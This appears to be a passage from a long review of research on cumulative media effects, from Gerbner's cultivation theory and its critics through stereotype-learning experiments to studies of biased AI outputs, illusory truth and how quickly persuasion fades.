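Researchers distinguish first-order effects, which are shifts in people's estimates of how common something is, from second-order effects, which are shifts in attitude, such as becoming less trusting. Gerbner and colleagues measured trust with three questions, including whether most people would take advantage of you if they got the chance, and combined the answers into a Mean World Index. The index's correlation (r) with hours of viewing was .12, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no linear relationship.

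First-order and second-order effects don't have to occur together. In a telephone survey of 101 people in a Midwestern state, television viewing was modestly related to fear of violence but not to estimates of the probability of crime. The student's expectation that people who disappoint once will do it again is closer to a second-order effect, and a question about percentages might not detect it.

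The income result is an example of mainstreaming, in which heavy viewing brings groups with different starting points closer to the same outlook. Mainstreaming can lower trust in one group and raise it in another. White respondents who watched more were less trusting. Non-white respondents were less trusting than white respondents on average, but those who watched more were slightly more trusting.

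Resonance is television's stronger influence on people whose own lives match what they see on the screen. One survey included the false statement that elderly people are more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime. Heavy viewers were 13 percentage points more likely than light viewers to agree among respondents over 55, but 3 points less likely among those under 30.

The table gives correlations between television viewing and an index of five questions about crime and violence from the 1979 survey. The correlations in the right-hand column are adjusted for sex, age, income, education, race and newspaper reading. The one for all respondents combined is also adjusted for how urban the area was.

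| Group | Correlation with viewing | After all adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | .16 | .10 |
| City, low income | .26 | .13 |
| City, high income | .05 | .00 |
| Outside cities, low income | .10 | .10 |
| Outside cities, high income | .20 | .12 |

Resonance could explain why the correlation in cities is higher among poorer people, who presumably live with more crime. Mainstreaming could explain why the correlation outside cities is higher among the better-off before adjustment. Together, the two ideas can explain almost any pattern. Gerbner and colleagues state that a negative correlation in some groups can count as evidence of cultivation, as a positive one can. This makes the theory very hard to refute unless researchers predict beforehand which groups will show which pattern.

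### Hughes, Hirsch and the problem of third variables

People who watch a lot of television also differ from other people in income, education, age and how much time they spend at home. Any of these could affect both viewing and fear. In its early reports, Gerbner's group adjusted for such differences mainly one at a time. Around 1980, the sociologists Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch reanalysed the same national surveys, adjusted for several differences at once, and found that most of the associations largely disappeared. Hirsch also found that people who watched no television were more fearful than light viewers, although they should have been the least fearful if fear rises with viewing.

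Gerbner and colleagues partly conceded the point. They had earlier reported that heavy viewers felt more alienated, for example more often thinking that the average person's life was getting worse. They now accepted that this overall association seemed to disappear when they adjusted for all the control variables at once. But they objected that an overall correlation of zero can hide a real one within a group. Among people who had been to college, the correlation was .14 and remained .14 after all the adjustments, while among people who had not finished high school it was about zero. As the table shows, the correlation for beliefs about crime also remained after adjustment, though it fell by more than a third.

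The reply is reasonable but limited. A correlation that remains after seven adjustments could still be due to an unmeasured difference, such as poor health, which keeps people at home and may also make them feel vulnerable. Choosing a subgroup after seeing the data is also risky, because with enough subgroups some will show a correlation by chance.

A Toronto survey by Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald had raised a similar problem. Heavy viewers were more afraid, but viewing no longer predicted fear once the researchers accounted for neighbourhood crime, so they concluded that crime explained the link. Gerbner and colleagues pointed out that the link was strongest in high-crime areas, and took this as a sign of resonance.

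Fear could also lead people to watch more television, since those who are afraid to go out at night have more time for it. To separate the two directions, researchers need to follow the same people over time, as Gerbner's group did with 349 pupils at a New Jersey school. Pupils who watched more in the second year of the study were more fearful and mistrustful in the third, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers, their IQ and their families' social position. The researchers also took account of errors in measuring both viewing and beliefs.

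This is the best evidence for a causal effect in the 1980 report. However, fear and mistrust also seemed to influence later viewing. Gerbner and colleagues respond that one direction doesn't exclude the other. That is true, but it means that some of the correlation in ordinary surveys probably arises because fearful people choose to watch television. One year is also a short time to test a theory about lifelong viewing.

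### Why easily remembered examples seem common

Gerbner's group showed little interest in what happens inside a viewer's mind, because they regarded cultivation as a process in society. The consumer psychologist L. J. Shrum proposed a mechanism, which *Life according to television* (Bilandzic and Rössler, 2004) includes in a two-step model. First, viewers store bits of what they see, often without meaning to. Later, when asked for a judgement, they use whatever comes to mind easily and treat it as typical.

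Almost nobody has looked up the figure for the question about violence in a given week, and people answering a survey have little reason to think hard about it. Heavy viewers can immediately recall many shootings, most of them fictional, which makes violence seem common, so they give higher estimates than light viewers, who recall fewer. This can happen even if viewers don't believe television is realistic, as long as they don't stop to consider where their examples came from.

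On this account, people construct some survey answers on the spot, and Bilandzic and Rössler note that a question's wording and the questions before it can then influence those answers. The mechanism also doesn't require years of viewing. A person who watched three crime dramas this week may recall shootings easily because they saw them recently, and heavy viewers are more likely than light viewers to have watched something violent last night. The same survey result could therefore come from an effect that fades within days but is renewed by habitual viewing.

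If remembered examples were the whole explanation, people who watch a lot of crime drama should be especially likely to overestimate crime. Bilandzic and Rössler reviewed nine studies of crime programmes, and seven showed no positive correlation between watching them and holding crime-related beliefs. In six of the nine, watching some other type of programme was more strongly linked to those beliefs. One possible reason is that crime dramas usually end with the criminal's arrest, which may be reassuring. Another possible reason is that fear influences what people watch, leading fearful people to avoid crime drama and choose soap operas instead.

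### Fifty years of small correlations

After about twenty years of cultivation research, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found an average correlation of about .09. In 2021, a much larger meta-analysis combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples and found an average of .107.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in beliefs that viewing can account for, where variance measures how much people differ from one another:

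0.107² ≈ 0.011, or about 1%

The other 99% of the variation is associated with other factors, including measurement error. Suppose researchers divide people into heavier-viewing and lighter-viewing halves, and also into more fearful and less fearful halves. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 heavier viewers would be in the more fearful half, compared with 47 of every 100 lighter viewers. Whether a difference of that size can matter depends partly on how many people it affects.

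The average varied little between kinds of studies or over the decades, although television changed enormously. The correlation was stronger for total viewing than for particular genres, though this advantage shrank over time. Gerbner would have expected total viewing to matter more, since he thought the message was the same across programs. But the result would look the same if viewing hours partly reflected something else, such as being at home a lot. Smaller samples gave larger effects, which can happen when journals are more willing to publish a small study if its result is striking.

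Weak measurement could bias the figure in the other direction. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, reviewed the methods of the first two decades and found that researchers had always relied on viewers' own reports of how much they watched. When Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree compared viewing diaries with a simple scale from "never" to "often", the two agreed poorly for every type of programme except cartoons. Such random errors make a real correlation look smaller than it is. Potter also found that researchers used different cutoffs for light and heavy viewing, so three hours a day made someone a heavy viewer in one study and a medium viewer in another. Without a fixed cutoff, researchers have some freedom to choose the one that produces the clearest result, and Potter thought they should justify such choices.

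The more important problem for the cumulative-exposure model is that a stable correlation doesn't show that effects accumulate. One would expect an average of .107 if every year of viewing added a little fear, but also if viewing had its whole effect in childhood, if last week's programmes had a brief effect that this week's renewed, or if fearful people watched more. A survey that measures everyone once can't distinguish between these possibilities, even when a meta-analysis combines many such surveys.

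Researchers would need to know how many years each person had been watching, or to measure the same people several times and see whether the gap between heavy and light viewers grows. Potter found few studies that measured the same viewers repeatedly. Rodney Carveth and Alison Alexander asked soap-opera viewers when they had started watching and calculated years of exposure from the answers, but most studies asked only about viewing in a typical day or week.

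### Social media feeds and the language people use

The pattern seems to extend to social media. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan's *Cultivation and social media* (2023) combined 460 effect sizes from 66 independent samples and found an average correlation of .123. (Morgan also co-wrote Gerbner's 1980 report, so this is not an outsider's assessment.) Correlations were higher when studies measured exposure to specific types of content instead of general use, which fits with people seeing very different things on the same platform.

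*Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test by using records of behaviour instead of survey answers. The study used a dataset of 235 million posts from Bluesky, a social network where users can choose between many feeds, to examine whether people start to write like the feeds they use. It looked at three feeds: News, Science and Blacksky, which centres on Black users.

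For each feed, they compared what users posted after first engaging with it, for example by liking or reposting something, with the posts of people who never engaged with it. They gave each comparison user a made-up starting date and matched the groups on 520 measures of behavior and writing over at least the previous 30 days. The News comparison had 66,113 feed users and 74,850 others.

Afterwards, the feed users' posts were closer in meaning to the feed, by 0.51 standard deviations for Science, 0.40 for News and 0.19 for Blacksky. (A correlation of .107 corresponds to about 0.2 standard deviations.) Their use of pronouns and other small words was also closer to the feed's, especially on Blacksky, where the difference was 0.43. Their use of internet slang fell relative to the comparison group on all three feeds, but their scores on a standard index of analytical versus personal writing hardly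 differed, with a slight shift towards personal writing. The evidence that feeds make people write more formally is therefore mixed.

This design is much better than asking people how many hours they watch. Matching on earlier language accounts for the possibility that science enthusiasts already wrote like the Science feed, but not for the possibility that someone becomes interested in science in March and therefore joins the feed and starts posting about science. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their design "does not establish true causality".

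The measure of exposure is also indirect, because the dataset records when people first reacted to a feed, not when they first saw it. Some users also posted to the feed, and their posts may have helped define its average language, which would exaggerate the similarity. On every feed, users who reposted more wrote more like the feed. This looks a little like a dose effect, but people who repost a lot may just like the feed more, and on the News feed, users who posted more original content wrote less like it.

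The data stop in March 2024, and Pal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the changes last, grow or reverse. The study gives some support to the idea that people move towards what they repeatedly read, but it doesn't test whether the effect accumulates. Adopting a feed's vocabulary is also different from adopting its beliefs, and isn't necessarily harmful.

### Chatbots compared with television

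Gerbner justified measuring exposure by total hours of viewing by assuming that programmes carry a consistent message and that people watch by the clock instead of choosing by content. Bilandzic and Rössler report that research has contradicted both assumptions even for television, at least for facts such as crime rates, which genres portray differently.

The assumption of a shared message fits chatbots less well than television, because two users rarely receive the same answer. But millions of people use the same few models, and Muthukumarana and colleagues found that bedtime stories leaned the same way in all 15 models they could compare. Some slants may therefore be as widely shared as television's were. Others probably aren't, because models can adapt their explanations of policy to the user's politics, as Jain and colleagues found. If these adapted explanations changed people's views,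 heavy users on the left and right would move further apart, which is the opposite of mainstreaming. A comparison of all heavy users with all light users might miss this effect.

The way people use a chatbot also makes cause and effect harder to separate. Someone can leave the television on without wanting anything from it, but a chatbot user asks about what is already on their mind. A student who keeps asking whether engineering is worth it probably had doubts before the first question. If a survey found that students who have many such conversations are more likely to drop out, those doubts might explain both the conversations and the dropping out.

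It is less clear whether choosing the question makes people easier to influence. People presumably pay attention to advice they asked for, and resonance would suggest a stronger effect because the advice concerns their own lives, but the available evidence points slightly the other way. In the studies that Bilandzic and Rössler reviewed, more active or involved viewing weakened the link between television and beliefs in three cases and strengthened it in one. Hermann and colleagues found smaller effects when studies measured active use of social media. Active viewing and active social media use are not much like asking for advice, so researchers will have to test this with chatbots directly.

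The records also differ. Gerbner's group had coded the programmes in detail but knew only roughly how much each person watched. A chatbot company may have every answer a user received, with its date, but outside researchers usually can't see those answers or any coding of their slant. Jain and colleagues did have their volunteers' conversations, but used them to test the models, not to see whether the students had changed. With access to full histories, researchers could count the student's 360 exposures and score each for how far it leaned towards leaving. They could also randomly assign users to different versions of the same chatbot to compare people who get the slant with a control group who don't, which Gerbner thought impossible for television.

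## How people acquire stereotypes from repeated mild cues

A child who hears hundreds of bedtime stories about brave boys could come to think that bravery is for boys, even if nobody ever says so. Psychologists have tested whether cues this mild can produce stereotypes, which are beliefs that members of a group tend to share some trait or role. Because the researchers decide who gets the cues, their experiments are easier to interpret than comparisons of heavy and light television viewers, but most last only a single session.

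### Developmental intergroup theory

The psychologists Rebecca Bigler and Lynn Liben proposed developmental intergroup theory to explain how children can form stereotypes that nobody teaches them. The theory has three steps. First, something in a child's surroundings makes a difference between people stand out and seem to matter. The child then begins to sort people by that difference. Finally, the child attaches meanings to the groups, which may be true or false, flattering or not.

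Adults only need to give a child the idea that it matters whether someone is a boy or a girl. The child may then start looking for other differences between boys and girls, and find one in whatever happened at playtime.

Shutts and colleagues (2017) describe how often this first step happens. American adults regularly use gendered nouns and pronouns when they talk to children, and some teachers seat boys and girls alternately. Shutts and colleagues present the theory as one of several competing explanations of why young children pay so much attention to gender.

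The theory explains how a long series of harmless sentences could produce a stereotype, but it only partly fits the cumulative-exposure model because the sentences have no slant. "Good morning, boys and girls", for example, favours neither sex. A tester who compared a chatbot's answers about sons with its answers about daughters would find gender labels equally common in both. If the theory is right, an even-handed chatbot could still encourage stereotypes by mentioning gender where it is irrelevant, so the tester would also have to count those mentions.

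### Two weeks in preschool classrooms

Hilliard and Liben (2010), in *Differing levels of gender salience in preschool classrooms*, tested the theory with 57 children aged 3 to 5 from two preschools that were similar in class size and other important respects. For two weeks, some teachers drew attention to gender and others did not. Drawing attention to gender can be as ordinary as greeting the class as boys and girls or having them line up on separate sides (Medical Xpress, *Highlighting gender promotes stereotyped views in preschoolers*, 2010).

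At the start and end of the two weeks, the researchers measured the children's stereotypes, their ratings of other children and their own preferences, and observed whom they played with. In the classes where teachers made gender salient, the children's stereotypes increased, and they rated children of the other sex less positively and played with them less. The other classes showed no such changes.

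The children's own preferences for activities and occupations stayed the same in both conditions. A girl might have become surer that trucks are for boys while liking trucks as much as before. A study that measured only children's own preferences would have missed the effect.

This is the best evidence here that people can acquire stereotypes from everyday cues that don't state them. But the sample was only 57 children, and their responses were not independent. Children in a class share a teacher and play with one another, so if three girls stop playing with the boys, the boys' play changes too. Miller's warning about related groups of benchmark questions also applies here.

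The experiment also can't show whether the effect accumulated or whether it lasted once the teachers stopped using the cues. It took measurements only at the start and the end, so the change could have grown a little every day or happened entirely in the first two days. Some of the cues were stronger than any a chatbot can give, since lining up by sex physically separates the children.

### General statements about an invented group

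Linguists call a sentence like "Boys like blue" a generic, meaning that it attributes a property to a whole group without specifying how many members have it. In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek reported on experiments with an invented group, the Zarpies, whose members differed in age, sex and race. Some four-year-olds and adults heard generics about Zarpies, while others heard statements about individual Zarpies. Those who heard generics were more inclined to think of Zarpies as a distinct kind of person with a shared inborn nature, a belief psychologists call essentialism.

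Later work suggests that children's conclusions depend on more than the wording. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented group, using general statements about either biological or cultural properties. All the children thought the properties were more than a coincidence. The four- and five-year-olds thought the group's members had learned them from others, while the older children tended to attribute biological properties to an inborn nature and cultural ones to upbringing.

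A child who hears a general statement therefore seems to infer that there is a pattern to explain, and then supplies the explanation. This is close to what Bigler and Liben proposed for labels. For a tester, the difference is that a judge can spot a general statement in a single answer. A single-turn benchmark could easily penalise "People who let you down once usually do it again", for example, but the student's chatbot never says anything this explicit.

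### Repeated pairings against one explicit statement

If mild cues work by repetition, many of them should be at least as effective as one blunt statement. Benedek Kurdi and Mahzarin Banaji tested this in 2017 with 2,201 online volunteers. They summarise and reanalyse the results in *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements* (2019).

One group of participants saw 37 pairings, in which members of one category (people with square faces, for example) appeared next to pleasant pictures and members of another (people with long faces) appeared next to unpleasant ones. A second group read a statement that they would see such pairings but never saw any. A third group read the same statement and then saw 20 pairings. A control group saw only the pleasant and unpleasant pictures. All four conditions took the same amount of time.

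Kurdi and Banaji measured the result with the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. Square faces share a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another. Someone who associates square faces with good things will be faster in the first round. The score, called D, is the difference in speed adjusted for how much the person's response times vary. A score of zero means no preference.

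The statement was consistently more effective than the pairings, but its advantage was short-lived. Adding pairings to the statement never made a significant difference. The table shows how far each group's D score was above the control group's. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 606 people took the test 15 minutes after the learning phase.

| Condition | First ten trials | Last ten trials | After 15 minutes |
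|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings only | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Statement only | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Statement, then pairings | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The statement's advantage over the pairings fell from 0.25 to 0.10 within a single test, and after 15 minutes none of the three conditions differed significantly. Kurdi and Banaji conclude that learning from pairings is more durable, but that depends a little on the comparison. The pairings group's score hardly changed during the test, while the control group's moved towards zero, so the gap between them shrank by a third.

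One proposed explanation is that people remember a conclusion better when they work it out themselves. If so, an unstated slant might last longer than a stated one, because users have to infer it. The third group, which was told the conclusion before seeing the pairings, should then forget faster than the group that only saw pairings. It did during the first test, but after 15 minutes it had the highest average of all the groups. The explanation is plausible but far from established.

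### Four pairings worked about as well as 24

In another experiment in the same paper, Kurdi and Banaji tested repetition more directly by randomly assigning 1,145 people to see between 4 and 24 pairings of faces and pictures. Four pairings, which took about ten seconds, were enough to produce a clear preference, with a D score of about 0.31. Additional pairings had no detectable effect, and the most likely effect of each extra one was zero.

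The experiment is better evidence against steep growth than against slow growth, because the upper end of the margin of error was about 0.01 per pairing. At that rate, 20 more pairings would have added about 0.2, which is not trivial compared with 0.31.

If people did learn from a chatbot in this way, most of the effect of the student's 360 answers would come from the first few. The slant could still cause harm, but later exposures would add almost nothing, so the third premise would be wrong about how the harm occurs. Researchers could also detect the effect in an experiment lasting one evening.

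The result may not carry over so directly. The 24 pairings took less than a minute and a half, which is very different from 24 exposures on 24 days. They were also perfectly consistent, and the instructions told participants to learn which type of face went with which type of picture. Four examples are enough to notice a rule with no exceptions. A chatbot that puts leaving first in 52% of its answers gives the user a much harder pattern to learn, for the same reason that a tester needs thousands of prompts to detect it. Repetition could matter more for faint slants than for these obvious pairings, but the experiment didn't test that.

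Noticing the pattern seems to strengthen its effect. In Kurdi and Banaji's experiments, people who could recall what the pairings had shown formed much stronger preferences. But Olson and Fazio, in *Reducing Automatically Activated Racial Prejudice Through Implicit Evaluative Conditioning*, found that noticing isn't always necessary. They repeatedly paired Black people with good things and White people with bad things, without their White participants being aware of the pairings. The participants' automatic prejudice against Black people fell and remained lower two days later.

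Effects this durable are unusual in this field. Kurdi and Banaji cite a study by Calvin Lai and colleagues, who retested the methods that had changed implicit racial attitudes most successfully in immediate tests. After 24 hours, none still had an appreciable effect. Existing attitudes towards real groups appear to return quickly, perhaps because people's surroundings keep renewing them.

A warning can weaken the learning if people receive it beforehand. In another experiment with 1,365 people, Kurdi and Banaji told some participants that a computer had generated the pairings at random. Those who read this beforehand still formed preferences, but weaker ones than people who had been led to expect meaningful pairings. Telling people afterwards made no reliable difference. The experiment did not involve chatbots, but by analogy, a notice about a chatbot's slant might help more if people see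 it before they start using the chatbot than if they see it afterwards.

### Children learned from statements

Charlesworth, Kurdi and Banaji (2020), in *Children's implicit attitude acquisition*, repeated the comparison with 280 children aged 7 to 11. Some heard statements such as "Longfaces are bad, Squarefaces are good". Others saw Longfaces and Squarefaces next to pictures such as a puppy or a snake, and some got both.

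The children formed implicit attitudes after hearing the statements, and adding repeated pairings made no difference. Pairings alone had no measurable effect on children of this age in four versions. Those versions gave progressively more verbal help, explaining what to learn, which pictures were good or bad, and which group each face belonged to.

Younger children learned from pairings in another experiment. In *Evaluative Conditioning and the Development of Attitudes in Early Childhood*, Halbeisen, Walther and Schneider (2016) studied 153 German kindergarten children aged 3 to 6, who came to prefer unfamiliar things that had appeared with things they liked. One possible reason for the difference is that preferring a particular thing is easier than extending the preference to a whole group, as stereotyping requires.

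Gonzalez, Dunlop and Baron (2016) found that more than 800 children aged 5 to 12 formed new implicit associations quickly, whatever their age. The associations were about as strong whether they concerned liking or something more neutral, and whether they concerned people or objects. The result for neutral associations is useful because most of the pairing experiments measured only liking, which is different from holding a stereotype. The findings also point to the importance of first impressions, as Gonzalez and colleagues note, rather than to a slow build-up.

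These results are easier to reconcile with Hilliard and Liben's if children need words to tell them which groups matter than if they learn passively from repetition. The preschool teachers kept supplying those words, and two weeks of ordinary play gave the children plenty to interpret. The pairing experiments gave children very little time with invented groups that they would never meet again.

### AI-generated faces and judgements of real people

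People can also pick up stereotypes from pictures, which contain no explicit claims. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues reported in 2024 that online images show more gender bias than online text does. In their experiment, people who searched for images of occupations had more gender-biased beliefs afterward than people who searched for written descriptions.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied a slant in images that a user could easily overlook. Their prompts never mentioned looks, but human raters found the faces from all 23 image generators in the comparison more attractive than photographs of real people. On the two main automated measures, faces from prompts for White people also scored higher than those for Black or Nigerian people in each of 27 generators.

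To measure the effect on people, researchers asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Each participant saw eight profiles with one of three kinds of picture: ordinary photographs, retouched versions of them, or AI-generated faces. Participants also saw 12 other applicants mixed in with these, the same for everyone, with photographs of real people.

The participants who saw AI-generated faces judged those 12 applicants more harshly. They would have interviewed 72.5% of them, compared with 77.4% among participants who saw ordinary photographs, and rated them 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The applicants with AI-generated faces got slightly better ratings for both qualities, so a general dislike of artificial faces probably doesn't explain the difference.

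Eight exposures changed how people treated someone else, which supports the idea that mild content can matter. But the researchers had picked faces that earlier raters found especially attractive, averaging 5.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. Two of the three differences were barely statistically significant. The ratings came in the same session as the exposure, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

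The images seem to have raised the standard against which people judged real applicants, who then fell short of it. This differs from cultivation, in which people's judgements move closer to what they have seen. A study that measured only movement towards the slant could miss this kind of harm.

### Stereotyped writing suggestions

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested the next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard, a form of AI that many people use all day. They asked 414 people to continue seven short stories, with openings such as a visit to the doctor or a new president's first 100 days. Seventy-four people wrote without suggestions. The other 340 got suggestions that, depending on the story, either followed a stereotype (the doctor is "he") or went against it (the doctor is "she").

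The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Stereotyped suggestions never made a significant difference compared with no suggestions. Counter-stereotyped suggestions did for all three characters, making male characters rarer, female characters more common, or both. But people more often rejected words that would make a president or detective female than words that would make one male. Even when every suggestion went against the stereotype, male characters outnumbered female ones.

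The increase in the ratio of men to women among presidents, from 14.7 to 34.3, means little. Given the number of writers, the ratios work out to 44 men and 3 women without suggestions, and 103 men and 3 women with stereotyped ones. Most people who gave the president a gender already chose a man, so stereotyped suggestions could hardly change anything. With only 74 people writing unaided, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

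In a short experiment, a slant that agrees with what someone already believes may produce little measurable change, while a slant against it produces change immediately. The agreeable slant might still do harm by maintaining a belief that would otherwise have weakened. Gerbner believed that experiments were badly designed to detect this effect.

Baumler and Daumé measured what people wrote and did not design their study to detect lasting changes in belief. The direction of the suggestions varied from story to story, so one writer could get suggestions that leaned in opposite directions within minutes. Before asking writers about their views of different groups, the researchers gave them a one-minute break with a video of kittens to reduce any influence from the suggestions.

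### Whether the bias outlasts the system

Someone can follow a biased suggestion without adopting the bias. To tell the two apart, researchers take the system away and see what people do on their own.

Studies conflict on whether people keep an AI's biases after they stop using it. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people used suggestions from a biased AI to decide how much to bid for a rental house. When the AI explained its suggestions, people's decisions became more biased against Black hosts, but this effect disappeared once the suggestions stopped. In a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, participants who did a simulated medical classification task with an AI that made systematic errors kept making the same errors when they later worked without it.

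The tasks may explain the difference. People deciding on a rental bid can rely on their own experience, whereas participants in an unfamiliar diagnostic task may have treated the AI's answers as lessons in how to do it. If that is right, the effect of a chatbot's slant should last longest in users who know least about the subject, such as a child hearing about an occupation for the first time. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly.

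Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot have studied something closer to a gradual build-up. In their experiments, people who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves, and more so than people who interacted with other humans. Participants often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them. Some of the judgements concerned faces and emotions, and others concerned social groups. The interactions were brief and came one after another, so they resemble a single long session more than regular use over six months.

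*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) measures readers' own associations, as a test of stereotype learning must. The researchers randomly assigned adults in the United States to four groups to compare ways of replying to stereotypes. Participants read ten short conversations in the style of social media and then took an online Implicit Association Test on gender. The researchers also asked them which replies seemed effective, to compare those opinions with the measured effects. The same design could test slanted chatbot answers, but an immediate test after ten conversations can't show whether any effect lasts a week.

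None of these experiments with images, algorithms or written suggestions lasted for weeks, and none measured users' stereotypes before and after a period of ordinary chatbot use. The longest exposure was two weeks, in Hilliard and Liben's classrooms, where teachers gave the cues.

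## When repeated exposures add up, level off or fade

What twenty weeks of the preschool teachers' cues would have done, instead of two, depends on how much each new week adds and how much of the earlier effect is still there when it arrives. A simple formula keeps track of both:

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + βd

Here x(t) is how far a person's belief has shifted after t weeks, in standard deviations. The weekly dose is d, and β (beta) is the shift that one unit of dose produces. The retention rate, ρ (rho), is the share of the existing shift that remains a week later. Each week the person keeps that share of the old shift and gains a new shift of βd.

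The third premise holds that effects add up faster than they fade. In this model the weekly gain, βd, stays the same, but the weekly loss, (1 − ρ)x, gets larger as the shift grows. If ρ is below 1, the loss eventually catches up with the gain and the shift stops at a plateau:

βd = (1 − ρ)x, so x = βd/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is exactly 1, nothing fades, and the shift grows by βd every week for as long as the exposure continues.

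### Why eight weeks reveal so little

Suppose a chatbot's slant shifts a belief by 0.01 standard deviations a week, far too little to notice. The table shows the total shift if 95% of it carries over from each week to the next, and if all of it does.

| Weeks of exposure | Shift if ρ = 0.95 | Shift if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| 26 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 104 | 0.20 | 1.04 |

After two years, the first person has reached the plateau of 0.01/0.05 = 0.20. If beliefs follow a bell curve and both people started in the middle, the first would now be past 58% of other people, and the second would be past 85% and still moving.

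After eight weeks, the length of one recent experiment that exposed people to a politically slanted chatbot, the two differ by only 0.013, a gap that would take nearly 100,000 people per group to measure reliably. In practice the problem is worse, because researchers don't know the weekly gain either, so they can hardly distinguish a modest plateau from unlimited growth in a short study. A shift of 0.067 at week eight could come from a weekly gain of 0.01 with ρ at 0.95, or from a weekly gain of 0.0084 with no fading. The first would level off at 0.20, while the second would reach 0.87 after two years.

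The formula is also too simple. It treats β, ρ and d as constants, and there is evidence that each of them can change.

### How much another repetition adds

If β were constant, the hundredth exposure would add as much as the first. Psychologists have examined this with the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after seeing it before. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones.

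Most of these studies compared new statements with ones people had seen once before, so they don't show the effect of a fiftieth exposure. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel sent 435 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days. Each message contained a true or false trivia statement and asked how interesting it was. In a final survey, participants rated how true the statements were on a six-point scale. By then they had seen some statements 16 times, others 8, 4 or 2 times, and others only in the survey itself.

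Belief kept rising up to 16 viewings, but each doubling added about 0.2 points, so going from 8 viewings to 16 raised belief no more than going from 1 to 2. Repetition increased belief in false statements as much as in true ones. Spacing the messages several days apart rather than showing them on consecutive days made no detectable difference, but the consecutive messages were also closer to the survey, which may have hidden an advantage of spacing.

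Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times in one session of about an hour and tested 57 people a week later. On a six-point scale, new statements averaged 3.64, statements seen once 4.26, those seen nine times 4.78, and those seen 27 times 4.87. The first viewing added 0.62 points, while the last 18 together added 0.09, which could easily be chance. With so few participants, the experiment can't show whether belief had stopped rising or was still rising slowly.

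In the formula, β gets smaller as exposures accumulate. If the student's beliefs followed the same curve as in the text-message study, half of the growth between the first answer and the 360th would occur by the 19th, which the student would read on about the tenth evening. Another six months of answers would add only as much as the second answer did. In the worked example, if the first week produces a shift of 0.01 and each doubling of the time adds another 0.01, the total after 104 weeks is about 0.08 instead of 1.04, even if nothing fades.

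The reason β falls is less certain. Fazio and colleagues simulated memory with two models, one in which people stored every repetition equally well and one in which they stored familiar statements less faithfully, perhaps because they paid less attention. Only the second model reproduced the curve, but the researchers point out that a good fit doesn't prove that memory works this way.

The student's case also differs from these experiments in ways that could make the effect of repetition weaker or stronger. The experiments repeat trivia statements word for word, whereas the chatbot never states that leaving is better. Ye and colleagues discuss an argument by Udry and Barber that repetition increases belief only if the repeated statements convey the same meaning, and it is unclear whether a shared emphasis across hundreds of different answers would count. On the other hand, each answer is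 new, so attention may not drop as it does when someone reads the same trivia statement for the ninth time. However, people believe repeated statements less readily if they had to judge whether the statements were true when they first saw them. A student deciding about a degree presumably thinks harder about whether the advice is right than a participant does about the truth of a statement they only have to rate for interest.

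### Repetition that backfires

β can become negative beyond some point. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like a neutral thing, such as an unfamiliar shape, simply because they have encountered it before. Hassan and Barber describe a meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues in which liking rose until about 62 exposures and then declined. They also cite a meta-analysis of advertising in which attitudes improved for about ten exposures and then worsened.

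At two answers an evening, the student would pass 62 exposures in the second month. The reversal concerns how much people like something they keep seeing, such as a shape, rather than whether they believe a piece of advice, so it doesn't mean the slant would start to work in reverse.

Suspicion may be a more relevant cause. Koch and Zerback had people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredits reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. Hassan and Barber report that repetition made the claim more believable but also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them. Because of that suspicion, they trusted the speaker less and believed the claim less, which worked against the gain from repetition.

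A user who notices a slant could react the same way. But seven identical sentences in one article are much easier to notice than a slant spread over months of separate answers. A milder slant lowers β because each answer has less force, but it may also keep β positive for longer.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Most of the evidence on ρ comes from politics. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) matched about 12,000 people, whom pollsters had interviewed on different days of the 2000 US presidential campaign, with the advertisements that had run in their area up to the day of their interview. Viewing an advertisement on the day of the interview had 38 times as much influence as viewing one in the previous six weeks. The effect shrank by half in about four days, and in only one to two days in races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives.

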